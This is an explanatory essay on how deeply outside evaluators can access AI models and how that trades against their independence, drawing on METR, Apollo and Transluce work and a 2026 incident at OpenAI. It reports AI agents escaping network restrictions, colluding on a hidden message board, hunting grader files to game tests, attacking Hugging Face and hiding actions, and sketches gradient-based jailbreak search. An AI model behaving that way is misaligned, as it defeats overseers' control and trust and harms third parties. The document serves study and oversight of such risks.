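# Depth of model access and the independence of AI evaluators

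## What access and independence mean, and why one tends to cost the other

Outside evaluators test AI models and the companies that build them, but do not work for those companies. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before selling them and let some outsiders test them too, while other outsiders work with whatever the public can buy. How far a reader should trust the results depends on the evaluators' access, meaning how much they could examine, and their independence, meaning how free they were to choose their questions and publish their answers.

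Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) limit the term to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, which includes both testing a chatbot's knowledge of biology and reviewing a company's security.

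Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The version that reaches customers is one of the last. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, what risks the developer sees in it and what tests support that view.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, with better prompts, better tools or extra training. If testers do this poorly, a dangerous model can look harmless. The model may also distort the result. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness, and worry that a model with this ability will behave better during tests than in ordinary use. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging.

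METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviours such as manipulation and builds tools for reading records of what models did. SecureBio works on biological dangers. Governments also evaluate models, through Britain's AI Security Institute and a US Commerce Department centre now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. So do university researchers and the groups that maintain benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Most academics and benchmark groups are unaffiliated researchers, who have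 no agreement with the developer and use only what the public can get. For much of their work, METR and Apollo are access-dependent evaluators, meaning they need access that a developer can refuse or withdraw.

### Four kinds of access

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which takes three terms from software testing and adds a fourth.

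With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs, as a customer can. That is enough to run a set of test questions, write prompts by hand to get past the model's safeguards, or have a program search for such prompts. Because the evidence comes from the real product, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. But nobody can try every input, so it is much easier to show that a failure exists than to show that none does.

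Grey-box access gives an evaluator some information about how the model produces its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Customers usually see only the token it picks. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can measure how likely the model was to give a different answer, whereas a black-box tester would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Grey-box access can also include the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide or summarise for the public. Reading it gives an evaluator a better chance of distinguishing a model that could not do a task from one that could but held back.

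White-box access covers a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts; its activations, which are the numbers that represent what it is processing as it produces an answer; and its gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. It lets an evaluator intervene in the model, while grey-box access mostly allows only observation. Gradients let the evaluator calculate a prompt that breaks the safeguards instead of guessing at one. The evaluator can also alter activations partway through an answer and see what follows. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can show whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back after a few examples. A developer can allow all of this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement in which the evaluator can run any of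 these procedures on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model, such as training data, code, logs and internal test results, along with the staff who can explain them. It is a separate kind of access rather than a level above the others. Evaluators cannot run tests without access to the model, but even with the full weights they cannot learn what the company's own tests found or how managers responded to the results. Knowing which tests the company has already run also lets an evaluator spend a short visit on others.

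The borders between these kinds of access are not settled. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper (2026), classify access to raw chains of thought and earlier checkpoints as black-box, since the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. They classify basic fine-tuning as grey-box, whereas the 2024 scheme required at least de facto white-box access for it. "Black-box" in a published evaluation may therefore mean an ordinary customer account or an unreleased model with its safety filters off and its reasoning in full view. The narrower meaning, only what a customer gets, is more useful for asking whose consent a test requires.

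### When the evaluator gets in

The same depth of access is more useful at some times than others. After release, an evaluator can test exactly what the public uses, but any harm may already have begun. Before release, a finding can still change the developer's decision, if the evaluator has enough time to make one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, but it usually won't have time to design new ones or find out why an old one failed. Developers also keep changing a model until late in the process, so even a long early evaluation may cover a version that is never released.

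Access during training is the rarest kind, and it lets evaluators answer questions that they can't answer by testing a finished model. They can compare checkpoints to find out when a behavior appeared and which stage of training produced it. They can also examine a model while the company's own staff are using it, which may be long before customers do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks arise during this internal use, so a test of the final checkpoint comes too late.

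### The parts of independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve under a strict reading, because an evaluator that can work only inside Anthropic's systems depends on Anthropic operationally, no matter who pays its staff. It helps to consider each kind of independence separately, because an evaluator can have some kinds and lack others.

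Payment is the most familiar part of independence. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies supply it with large amounts of free model usage. The consulting firm Accenture, by contrast, takes payment from Anthropic to evaluate Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better.

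Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer also chooses the evaluator, and that choice can extend to individual staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, discloses that OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce may ask for more access as its work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to give it.

Control of publication probably matters most to the public. Many contracts between developers and evaluators give the developer the right to redact non-public information from a report before publication. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Developers have a milder form of control when they publish the results themselves. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's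 *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

Last, a developer can end the arrangement, usually without having to cancel anything, by not inviting the evaluator to look at the next model. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had no formal arrangements or commitments of access in its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

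An evaluator can be independent of the developer but beholden to someone else. CAISSI is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Why one tends to cost the other

Deeper access tends to make an evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the developer owns the weights, the hidden reasoning and the internal records, and can grant, narrow, delay or withdraw access to them. Access does not logically require dependence, since a developer could open all its records to an evaluator it had not picked, did not pay and could not silence. Brundage and colleagues describe contracts that are negotiated case by case, on terms the public rarely sees, and that give developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.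 They also note that a company's statements about its own model rest on the best information but have the least credibility, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

A developer can limit an evaluator's independence even when it acts in good faith. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues point out that even grey-box access can reveal secrets, because an outsider can work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities. So a careful developer vets the evaluator's staff, has them work on its own machines and reads the draft before publication. Each precaution also gives the developer some control over the evaluator. Deeper access exposes more sensitive material, which calls for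 more precautions, and this is the main reason that independence tends to decrease as access deepens. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

An evaluator can have shallow access and still lack independence. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, OpenAI did not let it fine-tune the model or see the final version, and under a non-disclosure agreement METR had no right to tell anyone outside the company what it had found. Unaffiliated researchers are independent because they don't need anyone's permission, but working without permission limits them to shallower tests.

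Two exceptions show that the trade-off between access and independence comes from present arrangements and could change. The first is access required by law. Financial auditors can read the private books of listed companies because statute requires an audit, but the company still pays them, so they depend on it for income though not for access. The second is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outside evaluators get white-box access to these models without asking the developer, but usually don't get the training data, logs or earlier checkpoints. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations since March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers, and the three it marks as having no company involvement all concern Chinese open-weight models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

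Evaluation practice has changed a good deal in under four years. The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots, and METR later asked people not to call them audits. In 2024, METR and Apollo examined GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released its text version, according to the *GPT-4o system card*. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices or systems with some of the access its own staff have. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give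 a METR team "employee-like" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, however, says its own six weeks at OpenAI will not be comparable to that.

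## The case that outside querying is not enough

Evaluators who want more access than customers get argue that a model can pass every test an outsider can run and still be dangerous. Casper and colleagues made the general case in 2024, when outside testing of the leading models was almost entirely black-box, as far as was publicly known. Apollo Research has since added that models increasingly recognise tests and that some dangers arise before a model is finished.

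### What prompts alone can miss

A tester who can only send prompts sees a sample of the model's behavior. If she draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and the model handles all of them well, she can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. On a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that could still mean nearly 30,000 failures a day. Random sampling is even less likely to find rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears. So testers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, and their results depend on what they thought of trying. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

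Gradients replace some of this guesswork with calculation. The evaluator picks a harmful reply and measures how probable the model makes it after a given prompt. The gradient then gives a rough estimate of which substitutions for each token in the prompt would make that reply more probable. The evaluator tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person writing by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

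Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as prompts that researchers calculated using the gradients of an open-weight model and then found to work on the closed ones. An evaluator without access to a model's gradients can therefore sometimes use those of a different model. Casper and colleagues also concede that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. They argue that gradient-based and human-written attacks find different failures, so an evaluator limited to one method will miss some.

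An evaluator with white-box access can alter a model's activations directly instead of relying on prompts. This may trigger concepts such as deception more easily than any prompt could, and a model that still behaves well gives stronger grounds for confidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that would produce the same change.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed. Studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a model's safety training. So few examples can't teach a model much chemistry, so if it then gives competent answers about chemical weapons, it probably already had the knowledge. This hidden knowledge matters if the weights leak, or if the developer publishes them or sells fine-tuning as a service. It matters less if customers can only query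 the model, although a clever prompt may still bring the knowledge out.

Activations might also help to explain behaviour. Asking a model why it gave an answer doesn't work well, because its stated reasons often don't match what produced the answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With prompts alone, she can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but access to activations lets her train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user has said they are liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model almost certainly isn't adapting to that information, though she can only show that the classifiers she tried failed. If one succeeds, it shows that the model represents the user's politics, but not that its answers depend on them.

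Outside-the-box access also has more practical benefits. Setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months of trial and error, and an evaluator with the developer's code can skip most of that. Evaluators can also find problems at their source by examining the training data. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that earlier checks had missed. Casper and colleagues also expect that some developers would take fewer risks if they knew an auditor would read the records of their internal tests.

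They also think a weak audit can do harm. The public and regulators may trust a system because somebody audited it, without asking how much the auditor could see, and then demand less scrutiny. In 2024 they feared that black-box audits would become the norm, and noted that Google had lobbied the European Union in 2021 against direct access to source code. Access has widened since then, but mostly because developers chose to widen it.

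### Models that recognise a test

These arguments would apply even to a model that behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, gives outsiders a further reason to want access to its internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognised a test could show a black-box tester only good behaviour. The paper was a collaboration with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

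Models often write in their chain of thought that they may be in a test. Developers have reported this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described a rise in such statements from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the test would score them.

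Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether this awareness changes its behaviour. When they removed passages in which it speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers cannot run this experiment because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through a task.

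Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model expressed that awareness in words. Written reasoning may also become less available. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in readable text, and much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

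Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 figures support a weaker claim. A tester who did not intervene in the model's reasoning would have measured about half the true rate of covert action, a serious error, but would still have detected the behaviour. A model that hid the behaviour completely would be more frightening, but the argument for that case rests on what more capable models might do.

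Their demands follow from these worries. They want evaluators to have raw chains of thought, to see when a model suspects a test. They want them to have fine-tuning access and versions of the model with reduced safeguards, because safety training may suppress a tendency without removing it. They also want them to have activations, to look for suspicions and goals that the model doesn't write down, along with all relevant tools. Where a developer has built a way to turn down a model's internal sense of being tested, they want evaluators to have an endpoint (a connection for sending prompts to the model) that lets them do the same. When Anthropic turned down this sense in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

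Apollo and AVERI also propose a principle of parity. If a developer's own testers used a kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would find it hard to call a method useless or impractical when its own staff rely on it. The European Union's Code of Practice already lists chains of thought, activations and gradients among the things that in-house evaluators may need. But parity only covers the kinds of access that the developer's own testers use. A company that never fine-tunes its models to look for suppressed abilities would not have to let outsiders do so, which is why the separate list of minimum access matters.

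### Problems that arise during training and internal use

Even full access to a finished model may come too late to detect scheming. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that evaluators could miss it if the model misbehaves only when nobody can catch it and they can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might scheme more clumsily or reason in ways that are easier to follow. Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming would be much easier to spot during training, but thinks it likely, and argues that even a plausible chance justifies building the capacity to check.

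It proposes three kinds of assessment. In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test a series of checkpoints and look for tendencies that appear and then vanish from view. In a data inspection, they examine what the developer trained the model on and which behaviour it rewarded. In a process review, they examine the developer's decisions during development. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on nicer-looking examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but repeating it enough times may teach the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and someone who sees only the final version can't tell how many times it was done.

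Apollo also points out that such work could run alongside training, whereas testing a nearly finished model delays its release. UK AISI, a British government institute, has likewise suggested testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training beats the previous best results on general benchmarks.

The same argument applies to internal use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done. A tester limited to public products cannot observe such incidents.

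### The Hugging Face incident

The best example so far comes from OpenAI, which in May and June 2026 began training several research models that it never planned to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents running on these models got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and stop them from contacting one another. One left a note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May an agent had reached the open internet.

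In July OpenAI gave agents a set of cybersecurity tests, some of which turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board, where they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

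OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw some of the forbidden activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, after a security alert the day before.

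These dates matter more to the argument about timing than the details of the attack. Nobody outside could have tested the main model, because no customer ever had it. A pre-release evaluation wouldn't have covered it either, since OpenAI planned no release. Constantin adds that European reporting rules may not cover a model used only internally. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Checkpoint evaluations and data inspections are supposed to catch this kind of trend.

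It is much less clear that an outside team would have caught it in time. OpenAI found the trend after using hindsight to improve its monitors. Its own staff had more access than any evaluator is likely to get, and some of them saw the early signs, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know how significant the message board was. Apollo's general view is that developers investigate training mainly to fix product problems, so an outsider whose only job is to look for misbehaviour might have pressed harder. That seems plausible to me given the incentives, but the incident can't confirm it.

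METR's investigation shows how much deep access can add after the fact, and the limits of that access. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought.

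In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. But after reading the agents' reasoning and messages in the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. It also found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

Shortly before the first visit, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarised. The investigators received about half of what METR said was needed.

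| What METR wanted for such investigations | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Nothing: the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training |

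OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't put the model in a similar situation and see what it did. The agreed scope began on 26 June, more than six weeks after the first note between agents, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope also left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the new details of the attack.

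OpenAI also had the right to redact what METR published. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning. METR said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR's three investigators couldn't read even all the material they were given. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. More commonly, it made mistakes or sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wider access would have made this problem worse without more time or better tools.

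### Doubts about the case

Critics can fairly object that many white-box tools don't work well yet. Casper and colleagues call methods for reading knowledge out of activations imperfect, and describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. Apollo Research argues that even with perfect access, it isn't clear how to test for a scheming model, because nobody has yet seen one emerge in real use. Evaluators can't develop a proven method without seeing developers' most sensitive secrets, which developers have little reason to share until such a method exists.

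Apollo replies that developers could start small, by sharing an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value, or only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. This is a good argument for pilots but a weaker one for requiring full training-run assessments now. The objection is also weak against much of the list, because evaluators already know how to read a chain of thought, fine-tune a model and review a company's test results.

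Security is a separate objection, and it concerns both developers and evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as test questions they need to keep from developers.

Apollo also has an obvious interest in finding black-box testing inadequate. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper had 21 authors, three of whom worked at Apollo and contributed mainly to the parts on the limits of black-box testing, on interpretability and on the paper's wider implications. When Apollo announced the paper, it described evaluations based on interpretability as a core part of its vision. It now recommends that training-run assessments become standard and says it intends to carry them out.

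Apollo is at least open about its plans, and it doubts that its assessments would save developers much money by catching bugs, although that argument would help to sell them. More importantly, the case for deeper access doesn't depend on trusting Apollo. Anthropic produced the figures on unspoken evaluation awareness, and OpenAI took part in the experiment on o3. The two companies' use of deep access to check their own models is better evidence of its value than any evaluator's request for it.

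Casper and colleagues call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient", because the incentives of both developers and auditors can lead to audits that don't serve the public.

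## The case that cooperative access compromises findings

Critics of cooperative access agree that outside evaluators can find more when they have more access, but they doubt that the findings will be reported to the public as they would be if the developer had no say. In the strongest version of their argument, the developer makes a series of ordinary decisions about each evaluation, the evaluator makes ordinary adjustments in response, and the published findings end up more favorable to the developer than the evidence warrants, even though every sentence in them is true.

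### From one invitation to the next

The developer picks the evaluator, and competent evaluators disagree about which dangers matter most and how much evidence they need to call something a risk. A company that wants an easy assessment can therefore choose an honest evaluator whose views suit it, or one who specialises in a danger that the model probably doesn't pose. A team of biologists, for example, could do excellent work on a model and still miss that its real fault is ignoring instructions. Even a company that isn't seeking an easy assessment will tend to choose people it knows and finds easy to work with. OpenAI can choose individuals in the same way, because it has the right to approve each person Transluce sends.

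The developer and the evaluator then agree on the questions, the time allowed and the staff the evaluator may talk to. Because the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation left out training, METR could not say whether OpenAI's training decisions were to blame. An evaluator on a tight deadline is more likely to use its existing tests, which cover dangers people already understand. If the developer picks the staff, the evaluator may mostly meet people who run the company's safety work and sincerely believe in it. An honest evaluator will list these limits in its report, but many readers will learn only that METR investigated the incident.

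Free model usage is a less obvious source of influence. A single agent can use millions of tokens, and an evaluator has to repeat each task many times to measure how often something goes wrong, so free usage determines which tests an evaluator can afford. If developers stopped supplying it, METR would have to find donors to pay for it. A developer could also affect the results by approving usage quickly for one kind of test and slowly for another.

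Next, the developer reads the draft, which lets it correct mistakes and protect secrets. The public can sometimes see what a developer redacts, but it can't see what an author leaves out in advance to avoid an argument. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hid its actions from users in 6 of 40 tasks. The author could report that figure, or write that the model's reports to users were "incomplete in a small number of cases". Both are true, but readers can judge how bad the problem is only from the first.

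Comparisons are even easier to leave out. A company may tolerate a report that its model hid its actions in 15% of tasks, but object strongly to a sentence adding that a rival's model did so in 3%. An evaluator that works with both companies can avoid the dispute by writing separate reports based on slightly different tests. Evaluators may also never raise other subjects, such as whether the company's managers are trustworthy or whether the company should be building the model.

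Finally, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back, which could skew the overall findings even if no evaluator changed what it wrote. Suppose that half of all evaluators are harsh and half are mild, and that all are honest. Each year developers stop working with 50% of the harsh ones and 10% of the mild ones, and invite nobody new. After three years, 12.5% of the harsh evaluators and about 73% of the mild ones would remain, so about 85% of the remaining evaluators would be mild. Critics would have to show that developers do drop harsh evaluators more often, and there are too few evaluators for reliable statistics. In practice, evaluators can also see who gets invited back and adjust, and METR has acknowledged that its relationships with developers shaped its work.

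### Suppression, selective questions and undeserved credit

Critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that evaluators suppress findings, that they choose questions that produce fewer unwelcome findings, and that a developer gains undeserved credit just from being evaluated. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

Showing that an evaluator suppressed a finding requires comparing what it knew with what it published. The evidence could be an early draft, a private report to the developer or the testimony of former staff. A redaction by the developer isn't enough, because the evaluator may have fought to keep the passage. A restrictive contract isn't enough either. The non-disclosure agreement that covered METR's work on GPT-4 gave OpenAI the power to keep METR quiet, but it doesn't show that METR had anything alarming to report.

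Selective questioning is harder to prove because there may be no hidden document to find. Researchers could compare the questions an evaluator asks about companies it depends on with those it asks about other companies. METR's reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it wrote without the developers' involvement, make such a comparison possible. But the comparison would be rough, since access changes which questions an evaluator can answer. A record of every test an evaluator proposed and then dropped, with the reason, would be better evidence. Researchers could also check whether invited evaluators had examined the areas where problems emerged after release. A few misses would mean little because nobody can test everything, but misses clustered in the subjects most embarrassing to developers would be stronger evidence.

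The claim about undeserved credit concerns the audience, so it could be true even of an evaluator that asks exactly the right questions and publishes every answer. An experiment could test it by showing people the same system card with and without a sentence saying that outsiders had tested the model, and asking how safe they think the model is. If that sentence raised their confidence even when they learned nothing about the results, the developer would be getting credit just for having had the model tested. Casper and colleagues had a similar worry about weak audits. True statements can mislead in this way too. For example, a politician who hears that a model can't yet help to cause a pandemic may worry less about the next model as well.

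Each problem also needs a different remedy. A contract that guarantees the right to publish would help prevent suppression, but an evaluator who signed it could still avoid awkward questions.

### The argument for giving up on evaluations

In 2026 a critic who wants governments to ban superintelligence argued online that evaluations by groups such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI do more harm than good and that donors should stop funding them. Others who work on AI safety disputed much of this in replies.

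The critic also raised objections unrelated to independence. The critic argued that dangerous results matter only if the law stops a company from building or selling the model, and knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, delay or restrict one. The critic also said that evaluators were drawing money and talent away from efforts to pass such laws. In the critic's view, companies should have to show that their research is safe, but evaluators had reversed this burden of proof, so companies could carry on until somebody showed that a particular system was dangerous.

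The critic made the usual complaint that companies control access, and added that evaluators test models for free and advertise the companies as partners. The critic also argued that evaluators' silence about human extinction reassures the public that the matter isn't urgent, and listed personal links: METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Apollo's founders had left for Goodfire, and a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive.

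Defenders of evaluations replied that some AI laws already exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped bring such laws about. This only partly answers the critic, who wanted laws that require both outside audits and action on alarming results. A better reply was that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so evaluators are doing work that stricter laws will need. One defender compared this to the regulation of medicines in the United States, where drug makers did not have to prove that new drugs work until 1962, after decades of weaker rules.

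The same defender also rejected the argument based on personal links. They said that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and that many of those who do have worked at an AI company, much as financial regulators hire from Wall Street. They added that sharing a house with someone doesn't mean agreeing with them, and another commenter noted that the house-sharing was nine years earlier. On this view, critics should judge evaluators by what they have done.

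The critic answered that such links are still evidence, even if they prove nothing alone, and that outsiders need such evidence because organisations control what they publish about themselves. Another commenter thought that evaluators and developers belong to one social circle with similar beliefs, and that a competent evaluator from outside it would help. This seems right, since people who think alike tend to overlook the same things, which makes selective questions more likely. But we can infer little from a shared circle about whether anyone has hidden a finding.

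The critic's most serious evidence was a report that insiders had said privately they could not publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to their models. The defender who dismissed the personal links called this a much better criticism. The report is anonymous and second-hand. If accurate, it is evidence of self-censorship, but it doesn't show whether the insiders held back test results or only opinions. The critic also had an interest in the outcome, as an adviser to a campaign group and someone who recommended that donors support it instead.

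### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Those insiders were afraid of losing access. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the related worry that a developer's own staff might be afraid to talk to evaluators.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the summary in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

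OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). "Beyond" suggests that some of the alleged mishandling did involve that work. OpenAI also said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

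The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a four-page letter and social media posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had looked at an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had later asked IT to remove it, without success. The three also denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

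According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, the nonprofit that supplied one of the three investigators for METR's inquiry. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

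The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages look suspicious in a leak inquiry because they destroy the record, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, and the accounts of what it told the three researchers in private are their own. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient.

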